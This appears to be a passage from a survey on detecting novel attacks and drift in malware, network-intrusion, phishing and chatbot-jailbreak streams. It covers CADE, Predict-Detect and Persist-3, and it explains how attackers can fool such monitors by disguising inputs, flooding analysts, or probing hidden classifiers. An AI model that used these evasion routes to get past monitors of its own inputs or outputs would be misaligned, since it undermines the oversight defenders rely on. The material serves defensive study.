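Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this on FakeDoc, an Android family they had left out of the training data. Copying 45 features on average cut the mean distance to the nearest centre from 5.36 to 0.07. Copying the same number of randomly chosen features left it at 5.42. The usual way of explaining a classifier is to look for features that would move the file across the decision boundary. Copying the features found this way reduced the distance only to 3.96. Files from a new family can lie so far from the boundary that small changes never move them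 across it, so the search gets no feedback about which features matter.

For one FakeDoc file, the nearest family was GingerMaster, and many of the selected features involved reading and sending text messages. FakeDoc makes money by subscribing its victims to premium text services, so the method identified the right difference. It did less well on network traffic. For the Infiltration attack, the mean distance fell from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the altered flows came close enough to no longer be flagged.

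### Tests with one family held back

The main experiments held one family out of training at a time. The first experiment used 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families. The researchers trained CADE on the older 80% of the apps from seven families, then tested it on the newer 20% and all the apps from the eighth. The second experiment used flows from CIC-IDS2018, with legitimate traffic and three kinds of attack: password guessing, the Hulk flood and Infiltration. One baseline was an autoencoder without the contrastive loss.

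| Average F1 score | Android malware | Network flows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A detection is correct here if the monitor flags an input from the held-back family, so a high score shows that the monitor detects novelty, but not that anyone has identified the input as malicious. The gap between CADE and the plain autoencoder is good evidence that the contrastive loss helps, since the two networks are the same size and use the same kind of distance rule.

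New inputs were far more common in these tests than they would be in most networks. Judging by the class sizes, the held-back attack made up between 28% and 71% of the test flows. If a third of the inputs are new, a monitor with CADE's average precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.93 wrongly flags about 0.9% of familiar inputs. If only one input in a thousand were new, about 9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. That may be acceptable for a list that an analyst reads from the top, but not for automatic blocking.

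The Android test also contained no legitimate apps, so it can't show how often CADE would flag harmless new software.

Some of CADE's false positives were reasonable. When the researchers held back a family called FakeInstaller, the time-based split left few early examples of two other families, and CADE flagged many of their later variants. An analyst would probably want to see those variants.

The security company Blue Hexagon supplied 20,613 malicious Windows programs from 395 families for a harder test. CADE trained on the most common families and then had to flag the rest in the following month's samples.

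| Known families | New families | Precision | Recall | New families with at least one detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 161 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 153 |
| 15 | 155 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 140 |

Recall fell as the number of known families rose from 5 to 15. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to new variants of known families, some of which had drifted further than the new families had. They had too few samples per family to test more families. A commercial product may need to cover hundreds, and the downward trend is a reason to doubt that the 0.96 from the smaller tests would hold at that scale.

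### What to do with a flagged input

The most cautious response is for the system to withhold its verdict, reporting neither "malicious" nor "legitimate". *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) notes that Transcendent, a successor to Transcend, can reject doubtful predictions this way.

A deployed system still has to handle the flagged input. A mail server can hold an attachment for an hour, but a network device has to forward or drop a packet at once. During a new type of flood, forwarding all doubtful traffic lets the flood through, while dropping it all also cuts off legitimate users whose traffic has changed, for example because of a software update. Giving flagged traffic a lower priority, as ACC-Turbo does with its suspicious clusters, would be a sensible compromise where the attack works by filling a link.

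The operator can also send the input to an analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume in most of their experiments that analysts can examine the 500 most unfamiliar files in a month's collection, which is 8% of the files in their Windows data and 12% in their Android data. During a flood, a monitor that flags 1,000 flows a second would use up that budget in half a second.

Ranking by distance makes this worse. Flows from one attack tool resemble each other, so they have similar distances and appear together in the list. If they come first, analysts use all 500 checks on the same attack and never reach a quieter intrusion further down. An attacker could start a flood to hide such an intrusion.

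Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest grouping the flagged inputs into clusters and inspecting a few from each, although they didn't test this. It should work well for floods, where a few labels might cover thousands of flows. It also helps keep the quieter intrusion from being missed, as long as it ends up in a cluster of its own.

Once an input has a label, the defender can add it to the training data. In one of the CADE experiments, a classifier that separated malicious from legitimate Android apps had an F1 score of only 0.70 on a newer collection. The researchers added 150 apps that CADE had picked from that collection, with their correct labels, and retrained the classifier. Its F1 rose to 0.92, compared with 0.74 when Transcend picked the 150 apps. Which examples the defender labels can therefore matter a lot when labels are scarce.

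The retraining and test apps came from a random split of the same collection, which makes recovery easier than it would be against an attacker who changes tactics again before the labels arrive.

Thousands of copies of one flood attack can dominate the training data, and a few examples from each cluster would probably teach the detector nearly as much. If the defender labels every flagged input malicious without an analyst's review, the detector learns to treat new legitimate behaviour as an attack.

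### A check on every packet

A check on live traffic has to keep up with it. Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-NID*, built a monitor fast enough to run on individual packets. Its detector is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads a packet's bytes and some of its header fields, then labels the packet benign or malicious.

The monitor uses the detector's internal features, the numbers its inner layers compute. Two normalizing flows, models that estimate how probable a set of values is, learn what these features look like in the training data, one for benign packets and the other for attack packets. When the detector labels a new packet benign, the monitor marks it as novel if its features are improbable for benign packets. The operator keeps packets confidently classified as benign, drops those confidently classified as malicious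 and investigates the rest.

Unlike CADE, this design needs only two labels, benign and attack, so nobody has to sort the training attacks into families. It also focuses on the most dangerous mistake, classifying a new attack as benign.

Matejek and colleagues made packet-level versions of CIC-IDS2017 and another public dataset, UNSW-NB15, and left out one attack type at a time. Their detectors were over 99% accurate on familiar packets but labelled only about 1% of the novel attack packets correctly, an even steeper fall than in the Friday and Wednesday tests on flows. The monitor distinguished novel packets from familiar ones with an AUC of over 0.97. It took 23 to 60 microseconds per packet, compared with 144 to 2,418 for the detectors.

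The 1% doesn't apply to every attack. The paper mentions that some password-guessing attacks resemble each other so closely that leaving one out makes no difference.

Even with an AUC of 0.97, most of the monitor's flags could be false, because familiar packets outnumbered novel ones by between 600 and 2,000 to one. If the monitor caught every novel packet and wrongly flagged just 1% of the familiar ones, it would raise 6 to 20 false flags for each correct one. A monitor that accumulates evidence over many inputs can tolerate such an error rate much better than one that judges each packet separately.

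The researchers removed all packets with empty payloads, which excludes most of the traffic in a SYN flood. A monitor of this kind also depends on what the detector's inner layers preserve. If the detector has learned to ignore the property that makes an attack new, the attack's internal features look ordinary and the monitor misses it. Matejek and colleagues call this feature collapse. The remedies they list include contrastive training, the method CADE uses.

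### Learning only what is normal

A defender can also leave attacks out of the training data altogether, as IDSMorph does. Some of these detectors are autoencoders that learn to rebuild normal inputs and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Others learn to predict the next event in a log and raise an alarm when the actual event was unlikely.

Detectors trained only on normal behaviour have no knowledge of attacks that could become obsolete, but an attacker can still evade them by switching to an attack that looks normal. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore goes too far when it argues that never having learned any attacks makes these detectors immune to changes in attacks. Its claim that they are affected more when normal behaviour changes has better support.

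The researchers worked with a Chinese power company that monitors the logs of critical machines in its grid. They trained one detector for each machine and counted false alarms over 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022. In week 9, their system, OWAD, tested whether normal behaviour had shifted and adapted the detectors for the two machines where it had.

| False alarms | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, never adapted | Week 18, adapted in week 9 |
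|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no shift found |
| Machine B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| Machine C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On machine B, the number of users and their file transfers had changed. Machine C had received a system update, after which its services started in a different order. Neither change involved an attacker. An analyst with 3,000 false alarms to deal with is unlikely to notice a real switch in attack tactics among them.

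OWAD converts the detector's scores into a form that it can compare over time, then runs a statistical test to check whether the new scores differ from the old ones. If they do, it selects as few new inputs as it can to represent the change, and an analyst removes any attacks from the selection. The detector then learns from the rest, while a penalty discourages changes to the parts of the model that still describe valid behaviour. On one machine, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, which an operator reviewed in half an hour.

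The analyst is essential here because a model trained only on normal behaviour cannot distinguish a new attack from a new legitimate habit; both depart from the norm. IDSMorph does without the analyst only by assuming that most traffic is legitimate.

The power company had no record of which attacks were real, so Han and colleagues couldn't check whether the adapted detectors missed more of them. They did have labels for a supercomputer's logs. In the first period after training, adaptation reduced false alarms on those logs from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. The drop in misses was small, though, and the anomalies weren't caused by an attacker trying to avoid detection.

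Monitors like CADE have the same weakness to some degree, since they also flag new legitimate behaviour. But they are trained on the old attacks, so they don't report each of those to an analyst again. A normal-only detector is attractive for a service whose legitimate use rarely changes, because it doesn't need retraining when attackers switch tactics. Where users and software change every week, it could easily create more work than it saves.

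### Attacks that look familiar

All these methods assume that a new attack looks new, but an attacker who knows about the monitor can try to make the input look familiar. If this works, the monitor misses the attack and also marks the detector's wrong output as trustworthy.

The designers mostly left this problem open. The CADE and OWAD papers leave it to future work. Matejek and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type are known to be vulnerable to deliberate deception, and they exclude attackers who know about their monitor. They treat robustness to novelty as a separate goal, which is reasonable for the many attackers who change tools for reasons unrelated to the defence but doesn't help against those who adapt to it.

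Yang, Lie and Papernot, at the University of Toronto, tested the objection by attacking two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. To their knowledge, nobody had attacked drift detectors for malware before. Their simulated attacker knows a tenth of the training data and modifies malicious programs in ways meant to keep them working. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the program legitimate and the drift detector leaves it out of the 500 files that analysts will inspect.

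Most of the modified programs fooled the classifier when it worked alone, but the same modifications worked less reliably against the classifier and monitor together. With CADE in particular, larger changes could lower the overall success rate, because the changes that made a program look less malicious also produced combinations of features that the training data didn't contain.

This is a point in favour of monitors, since the attacker has to meet two demands that can conflict, but the protection depends on the monitor's design. Transcendent, as the researchers configured it, measures how well an input fits a class by how far it lies on that class's side of a boundary. An input can lie deep inside the legitimate side without resembling any legitimate program, so Transcendent may accept it where CADE would flag it.

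Each modification targeted a stand-in for either the classifier or the monitor, never both. The study therefore probably overstates the protection, since an attacker who targeted both might do better. The paper's formula for CADE's score divides by the median distance, whereas the original divides by the median absolute deviation. If the experiments used the paper's formula, they tested a variant of CADE. The main results come from modified versions of malware that was already in the training data. The researchers report similar results for newer malware, but they didn't hold whole families out of training.

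The fixed number of inspections gives attackers another way to avoid being inspected. A program stays out of the top 500 if at least 500 other files look stranger. That is easy during a flood of unfamiliar inputs, so the attacker may not need to shape the program very carefully.

Retraining on flagged inputs also gives the attacker some influence over the monitor. In the Toronto poisoning tests, every added sample came from the attacker but had a correct label. Adding more of these samples sometimes made the attack less successful, because the autoencoder had to spread them out to tell them apart, which moved them away from the legitimate centre. Defenders shouldn't rely on this effect, because it happens to be a property of one kind of network.

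A better safeguard is to reserve some of the analysts' time for inputs chosen at random, including those that look familiar. An attacker can shape an input to get a low score but can't change its chance of being picked at random. If a disguised attack makes up 5% of all inputs, 50 random checks have a 92% chance of including at least one example. At 1% the chance is 39%, so random checks catch a large switch quickly but may miss a rare, targeted intrusion.

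## Keeping a second classifier in reserve to reveal a switch

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs fails when an attacker makes the new attack look familiar. Sethi and Kantardzic try to prevent this by limiting what the attacker can find out. They train two classifiers on different features and let only one decide which inputs to block. If the two disagree more often than usual, the system raises an alarm.

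### Drift as a response to the classifier

The design assumes that adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier. Attackers change the features the classifier uses to block them and have little reason to change the rest, so the defender's choice of classifier partly determines what the next attack looks like. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute an earlier statement of this view to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013).

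Suppose two features both equal 1 in legitimate inputs and 0 in malicious ones. If the classifier uses both, an attacker who sends enough test inputs learns to set both to 1. The attack then looks identical to a legitimate input, so retraining on these features can't help. If the classifier uses only the first feature, the attacker learns to change that one but gets no feedback on the second. An attack with the values 1 and 0 gets past the classifier, but checking the second feature still reveals it.

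This goes against the usual advice to build a classifier on every informative feature, which makes evasion as difficult as possible. Sethi and Kantardzic accept that their classifier may be slightly easier to evade, in the hope that the defender can detect the evasion and recover from it.

### How Predict-Detect works

Their system, Predict-Detect, works as follows:

1. It ranks the features by how well each one separates malicious from legitimate inputs in the training data. It then deals them alternately into two groups, so that both groups get some of the best features.
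2. It trains one classifier on each group. Both classifiers can read a complete input, but the training data for each has a constant in place of the other group's features, so it learns to ignore them.
3. The visible classifier makes all the decisions. The hidden classifier runs on the same inputs, but its output never leaves the system, so test inputs reveal nothing about it.
4. The system tracks how often the two disagree. This requires no labels.
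5. If disagreement leaves its normal range, analysts label the next few hundred inputs. If the visible classifier's accuracy on them is much lower than normal, the system retrains both classifiers. Otherwise it treats the alarm as false and discards the labels.

The measure of disagreement is a running average:

Dₜ = (1 − 1/N) × Dₜ₋₁ + (1/N) × dₜ

Here dₜ is 1 if the classifiers disagree on input t and 0 if they agree, and N sets the length of the memory. To estimate the normal level of disagreement and its standard deviation, the system repeatedly trains the classifiers on nine tenths of the training data and measures disagreement on the remaining tenth. In the main experiments, it raises an alarm when D is more than three standard deviations from that normal level.

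After a confirmed attack, the defender can rebuild the classifiers with the same feature split or a new one. Keeping the same split protects the hidden features, but the attack may have made some features less useful and left one classifier weak. A new split usually gives better classifiers, but it moves some hidden features into the visible classifier, where an attacker can probe them. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend keeping the old split as long as it gives acceptable accuracy.

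### An example with two groups of features

Suppose a filter looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The visible classifier uses features of the web address, such as its length and the age of the domain. The hidden one uses the page's content, such as where the login form sends its data.

| Page | Address | Content | Visible classifier | Hidden classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
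| Legitimate | normal | normal | legitimate | legitimate |
| Old phishing | suspicious | suspicious | malicious | malicious |
| New phishing with better addresses | normal | suspicious | legitimate | malicious |
| New phishing with both disguised | normal | normal | legitimate | legitimate |

Half of the pages are phishing. The classifiers normally disagree on 2% of pages, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the alarm level is 5%. The attackers then move to normal-looking addresses, but 60% of their pages still have suspicious content. Disagreement jumps to 31%, and with N at 500, the running average passes 5% after about 55 pages.

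Repairing the classifier takes much longer than detecting the switch. While the system collects 500 pages for labelling, the visible classifier lets through about 250 phishing pages, and it keeps missing such pages until the analysts finish labelling.

The alarm also depends on how common attacks are. If only 2% of pages were phishing, the same change would raise disagreement to about 3.2%, and the alarm might not go off for a long time.

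### Results on simulated attacks

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the system on four datasets: mouse movements by people and bots, phishing and legitimate web pages, handwritten digits (0 as legitimate, 8 as malicious) and artificial data. They turned each into a stream of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious, with a new attack starting at input 10,000.

The simulated attacker sends test inputs and sees only whether the classifier accepts them. It combines accepted inputs into new attacks and adds small random changes. To avoid borderline cases, it also trains several classifiers of its own on the test results and discards any candidate attack they disagree on.

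One baseline was MD3, an alarm that needs no labels, which the same researchers had introduced in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017). It monitors how many inputs a classifier is uncertain about. In this test, an input counted as uncertain if the members of a group of classifiers disagreed on it, and no feature was held back from the attacker. The other baselines were a classifier that never changes and one that receives every correct label immediately. The table gives accuracy in percent over the whole stream.

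| Dataset | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, new split | Every label available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Mouse movements | 74.3 | 73.9 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Phishing | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Digits | 71.9 | 71.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 95.6 |

A classifier that is almost perfect before the attack and misses nearly every malicious input afterwards would have an accuracy of about 74%. MD3 never raised an alarm, while Predict-Detect detected the attack on all four datasets. With a new split, Predict-Detect used 500 labels per stream, or 2.5% of the inputs. With the same split, it used up to 1,000 because of false alarms.

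In a longer test, the attacker probed the repaired classifier and attacked again, making five attacks in 100,000 inputs. Predict-Detect with a new split detected all five on every dataset. Its accuracy averaged 1.9 percentage points below that of the classifier with every label. MD3 detected two of the five attacks on two datasets and none on the others.

The longer test used 5,000 labels, or 5% of the stream, but that percentage depends on how often attacks occur. Each alarm in this test requires 1,000 labels, whether the next attack comes after 20,000 inputs or 20 million, so the number of labels per alarm is more useful for planning analysts' time.

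The disagreements can also make labelling more efficient when attacks are rare. In one test on the artificial data, attacks made up 5% of the stream and analysts could label only 25 of the 500 inputs collected after an alarm. When the system picked up to half of the 25 from the disagreements, about 12 were attacks, compared with about one under random selection. The F1 score over the stream was 0.84 with the targeted labels and 0.66 with the random ones.

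The comparison with MD3 is somewhat one-sided, because the simulated attacker avoids the inputs that MD3 looks for but does nothing to counter a hidden classifier. The low number of false alarms is also weak evidence, because the simulator draws all legitimate inputs from the original training data, so legitimate behaviour never changes. In live use, a software update could change one group of features and make the classifiers disagree without any attack.

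### The accuracy lost before any attack

Holding back features makes the visible classifier less accurate from the first day. To measure the loss, Sethi and Kantardzic compared one classifier using all features with the weaker of two classifiers using half each:

| Dataset | All features | Weaker half | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| Phishing | 96.3% | 92.1% | 4.2 |
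| Spam | 96.2% | 95.9% | 0.3 |
| SpamAssassin (e-mail) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 0.8 |
| NSL-KDD (network intrusion) | 98.1% | 97.1% | 1.0 |

These losses are small on four of the datasets, partly because several features carry much the same information, but on the phishing data the error rate rises from 3.7% to 7.9%. A defender could deploy the stronger half and lose less accuracy, but the alarm would then depend on the weaker half.

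Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how long an attack would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose half of the inputs are malicious and a successful new attack cuts accuracy to about 50%. To make up for the lost accuracy on the phishing data, the alarm would have to shorten each attack by about 9% of the time between attacks, or almost three days if a new attack came once a month. On the spam data, about five hours would be enough at the same rate of attack. A team that already inspects a random sample of traffic every day might therefore gain nothing from the split on the phishing data.

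Hiding fewer features is another way to reduce the loss. Predict-Detect still detected the attack when the hidden classifier had only 10% of the important features, but it raised one false alarm on the phishing data and two on the digits. With 25%, it raised none. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest hiding between 25% and 50%.

### When both classifiers miss the attack

If the visible classifier misses every attack of a new kind, the two classifiers disagree only on the attacks the hidden one catches. The strength of the alarm therefore depends on the hidden classifier's recall on a kind of attack that it has never seen either.

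The hidden classifier's recall should stay high if the attacker adjusts an existing attack until it passes the visible classifier and changes nothing else. Switching to an unrelated attack tool can change the features both classifiers use, even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector. When Bouke and colleagues left bots and infiltration out of the training data, models using conventional features and models using entropy features all had a recall of zero. Any two of those models would have given every one of the attacks the same label, "legitimate". Both feature sets come from the same flow records, so a hidden classifier with a separate source of data might have done better.

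The best way to apply the idea is probably to give each classifier features from a separate source. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of a login system that uses both a face and a fingerprint, where fooling one sensor doesn't fool the other. Splitting features by rank is riskier because it can put closely related measurements, such as a flow's packet count and byte count, into different groups. An attacker who changes one then changes the other without trying. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features can change together and mention more sophisticated ways to split them, but didn't test any.

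Other label-free alarms can also miss some changes entirely, as *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed for commonly used drift detectors.

### What an attacker can learn about the hidden features

Sethi and Kantardzic assume that the attacker knows which features the system collects but can't tell how much the hidden ones matter.

This protection seems weaker against an attacker who knows the design. The attacker can use test inputs to find features that don't affect the visible classifier, then guess that the hidden one uses them. Even without knowing how it uses them, the attacker may be able to evade it by copying their values from a legitimate input, provided that the attack still works with those values. A phishing page can copy a bank's layout exactly, but its login form still has to send the password to the attacker. The best features to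 hold back are therefore those that the attacker can't change without breaking the attack.

The defender's response can also leak information about the hidden classifier. After retraining, the visible classifier rejects inputs it used to accept, so an attacker who tries several versions of an attack can see which ones lead to a repair and which ones still work. Those that still work probably look legitimate to the hidden classifier too. The simulated attacker in these experiments starts from scratch after each repair, so the tests don't measure this risk.

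An attacker may not need to see inside the hidden classifier either. They could build a stand-in from similar training data, as Yang and colleagues did for malware drift detectors.

An attacker can also trigger false alarms by sending junk that makes the classifiers disagree. Each false alarm uses up hundreds of labels, and a few a day could keep the analysts too busy to confirm a real attack. Sethi and Kantardzic leave attacks on the labelling and retraining steps to future work.

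### Proactive adaptation in intrusion detection

Predict-Detect retrains on the inputs labelled after an alarm, which may contain few examples of older attacks, so the retrained classifier could forget how to detect them. DriftXpert, the intrusion detection system in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, focuses on this risk. The paper calls its approach proactive, meaning that the system checks recent traffic for drift at regular intervals. DriftXpert still adapts only after the traffic has changed, whereas Predict-Detect prepares for an attack by holding back features before deployment.

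DriftXpert's alarm uses distance from known groups of traffic. The detector's encoder stays fixed while the system sorts flows into clusters. A flow is an outlier if its distance from the cluster's centre exceeds

average distance in the old traffic + α × standard deviation

where α sets the sensitivity. The system then divides the share of outliers in recent traffic by the share in the old traffic. In one cluster from a company's network, 1,926 of 10,326 recent flows were outliers, compared with 39 of 4,265 older ones, a ratio of 20.4. A ratio above 1 suggests drift.

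The alarm needs no labels, but the retraining that follows does. To limit forgetting without storing old traffic, DriftXpert keeps the first layer of the network fixed, penalises the new model for moving away from the old model's internal representation, and averages the weights of the two models.

In one test on CIC-IDS2017, the old data contained password guessing and attacks from two denial-of-service tools, while the new data contained attacks such as bots, port scans and Slowloris. DriftXpert's update raised recall on the new attacks from 40% to 99%, but lowered recall on the old attacks from almost 100% to 75%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 10%. Even with DriftXpert, a quarter of the old attacks would get through if the attacker went back to them.

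On the company's network, updating the detector had a different drawback. Recall on the newer month's attacks rose from 89% to 98%, but the false-positive rate on the older month's traffic rose from 3% to 20%. If old patterns of legitimate use returned, for example after a seasonal change, the updated detector could produce many false alarms.

The stated threat model excludes adversarial drift, yet it also lists attackers who disguise malicious traffic as a normal change in legitimate traffic. None of the tests includes an attacker who reacts to the detector, so the results are evidence about adapting to new data but provide little evidence about deliberate evasion. This gap is not limited to one paper. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) describes the interaction between drift and adversarial robustness as insufficiently characterised.

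DriftXpert's alarm is also more vulnerable to such an attacker than Predict-Detect's, because it uses the same encoder as the detector. An attacker who learns to produce flows that the encoder places among legitimate traffic can evade both the detector and the alarm. Adding a hidden classifier with its own data source would make the alarm partly independent of the detector, but the main detector could not use that data.

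## Detecting a switch in a stream of jailbreak prompts

Predict-Detect waits for a series of disagreements between its two classifiers because a single disagreement is weak evidence. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, and programs search for others.

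*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents Persist-3, a detector for the moment when an attacker moves to a new method. An attack source, the paper's term for an attack method used against a particular model, corresponds to an attack mode. Persist-3 monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm if no known source explains the most recent ones. It should therefore raise an alarm when an attacker switches from a known source to an unknown one, but not when the switch is between known sources.

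### What a single prompt can't show

Most guardrails, the classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot, judge each prompt separately. Suppose one in 20 prompts from the known sources looks as unusual as the one that has just arrived. A single prompt like this is weak evidence of a switch. But if prompts are independent, five in a row would occur by chance in only about one in 3.2 million sequences of five. A guardrail that keeps no record of earlier prompts can't detect such a run.

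Industrial quality control has the same problem. A Shewhart chart compares each measurement with a fixed limit and ignores earlier ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a loss of information. The chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, so it works well for large changes, but it does poorly on small changes that persist.

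### The shortest possible delay

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with spotting a change in a stream as soon as possible without too many false alarms. Its central result is

delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) ÷ D

The delay and the time between false alarms are both counted in observations, and the logarithm is natural. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It is the average log ratio of an observation's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, taken over observations from the new distribution. D is zero if nothing has changed, and 0.5 if a measurement that follows a bell curve shifts by one standard deviation.

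With 10,000 observations between false alarms and a divergence D of 0.5, the delay is 9.2 ÷ 0.5, or about 18 observations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and the detector needs 9.2 units to raise an alarm without exceeding the permitted false-alarm rate.

| Divergence | Delay with 10,000 observations between false alarms | Delay with 1,000,000 |
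|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 184 | 276 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the delay in detecting a switch by only half, but reducing the divergence between prompts before and after the switch to a tenth makes the delay ten times as long. A defender therefore usually gains more from better features than from tolerating more false alarms.

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden was the first to study how small the worst-case delay could be, in 1971. The formula gives a lower limit on this delay, and a method called CUSUM comes close to it when false alarms are rare. CUSUM adds the log of the probability ratio for each observation to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. The total keeps falling back to zero before the change, then rises by D per observation on average until it crosses the alarm threshold.

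A chatbot's operator can't take the assumptions behind this formula for granted. The observations have to be independent, and the new distribution has to last until the alarm. CUSUM also requires knowing both distributions, but the defender doesn't know the new one. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) notes that the formula also assumes the new distribution doesn't depend on the detector's false-alarm setting.

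Not knowing the distributions may add little to the delay. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) constructs a detector that learns from the stream and still achieves the delay in the formula, at least in the limit of rare false alarms and a long period before the change. Earlier detectors of this type could have delays that grow with the square root of the time between false alarms rather than its logarithm. For 10,000 observations, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is 9.2. The paper also proves that reducing each observation to a single score can lengthen the delay, because it can discard part of the difference between the distributions.

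Their detector responds to any change, however, so it would also flag an attacker's return to a familiar method. Persist-3 is designed to ignore such switches.

### How Persist-3 works

For each new prompt, Persist-3 takes the following steps:

1. It reads the hidden representation of the prompt, which is a list of numbers that the attacked model computes internally before it answers. It compresses the list to at most 32 numbers.
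2. It measures the prompt's distance from the centre of each known source. The measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to directions in which that source's prompts vary little.
3. It converts each distance into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of the source's own prompts that lie at least as far from its centre.
4. It takes −log p as the evidence against each source and averages this over the last 10 prompts, separately for each source.
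5. It finds the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that best explains the last 10 prompts.
6. It raises an alarm if this lowest average has been at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

The p-value in the third step comes from calibration prompts, which are examples of the source that the researchers set aside when they calculated its centre:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) ÷ (1 + number of calibration prompts)

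If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far from the centre as the new prompt, p is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05, and the evidence against the source is 3.0. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

When prompts come from a given source, their p-values for that source are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average evidence against it is about 1. Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known sources. They chose 2.386, the lowest value that kept false alarms within about 3% of streams from one known source and 5% of streams that switched between two known sources. If the p-values were independent and perfectly uniformly distributed, the average over 10 prompts would reach this threshold by chance about once in 2,100 windows.

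Taking the minimum over sources prevents constant false alarms, because Persist-3 then raises an alarm only when the prompts fit none of the known sources. A prompt from source A usually lies far from source B, so the evidence against B is high even when nothing new has happened. If a poor fit to any one source were enough, every ordinary attack from A would trigger an alarm.

The minimum also makes the detector depend on the source with the fewest calibration prompts. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts. With nine prompts, the evidence against a source can't exceed 2.30. One such source would keep the minimum below 2.386, so Persist-3 could never raise an alarm.

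### A worked example

In an invented example, the mean evidence for the known source that best matches the prompts is 1 before the switch and 4 after it. Ignoring random variation, the window's average rises by 0.3 each time a prompt from after the switch replaces one from before it.

| Prompts since the switch | Average evidence over the last 10 prompts | At or above 2.386? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | no |
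| 4 | 2.2 | no |
| 5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 6 | 2.8 | yes |
| 7 | 3.1 | yes, alarm |

If the mean evidence after the switch were only 2.5, the average would cross the threshold at the tenth new prompt, and the alarm would come at the twelfth. With a mean of 2.3, the average would reach the threshold only by chance, however long the attack lasted. The delay formula doesn't apply here because it assumes the detector can keep adding up weak evidence.

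### False alarms after a known-to-known switch

The order of the fourth and fifth steps matters. Persist-3 averages over time before taking the minimum, so a single source has to explain the whole window. Just after a switch between two known sources, neither can do so because the window contains prompts from both.

Suppose the attacker switches from source A to source B, both known. On average, a prompt provides evidence of 1 against its own source and 4.6 against the other.

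| Prompts from B in the window | Average against A | Average against B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.08 | 3.52 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 3.16 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 3.16 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 7 | 3.52 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The lower average is above 2.386 three times in a row, so Persist-3 raises a false alarm at the sixth prompt. If the evidence against the wrong source were 4 instead of 4.6, the average would cross the threshold only once and Persist-3 would not raise an alarm. Requiring three crossings therefore removes some of these false alarms, but not those between very different sources.

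The risk of an alarm after a switch between known sources soon passes. Each alarm decision uses three overlapping windows of 10 prompts, which together cover the last 12. Once 12 prompts from the new source have arrived, the old source no longer affects the decision. In a test with 10,640 such switches, 507 were followed by an alarm, all within 11 prompts.

Taking the minimum for each prompt before averaging would avoid the problem in this example, since each prompt fits its own source well. But when Qian and colleagues tried that order, they detected only 40.0% of switches to an unseen source, compared with 45.2% using the usual order.

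### Comparison with a cumulative detector

The researchers compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which uses the same p-values but adds up evidence over the whole stream. For each prompt, it takes the highest p-value among the known sources and adds a margin for sampling error in the calibration data. It then updates a running total:

new total = (1 + old total) × (1 + λ × (1 − 2p))

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the total reacts. The total tends to grow when p stays below 0.5. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes methods of this kind as gambling against the claim that the p-values are evenly spread, with the total as the gambler's winnings.

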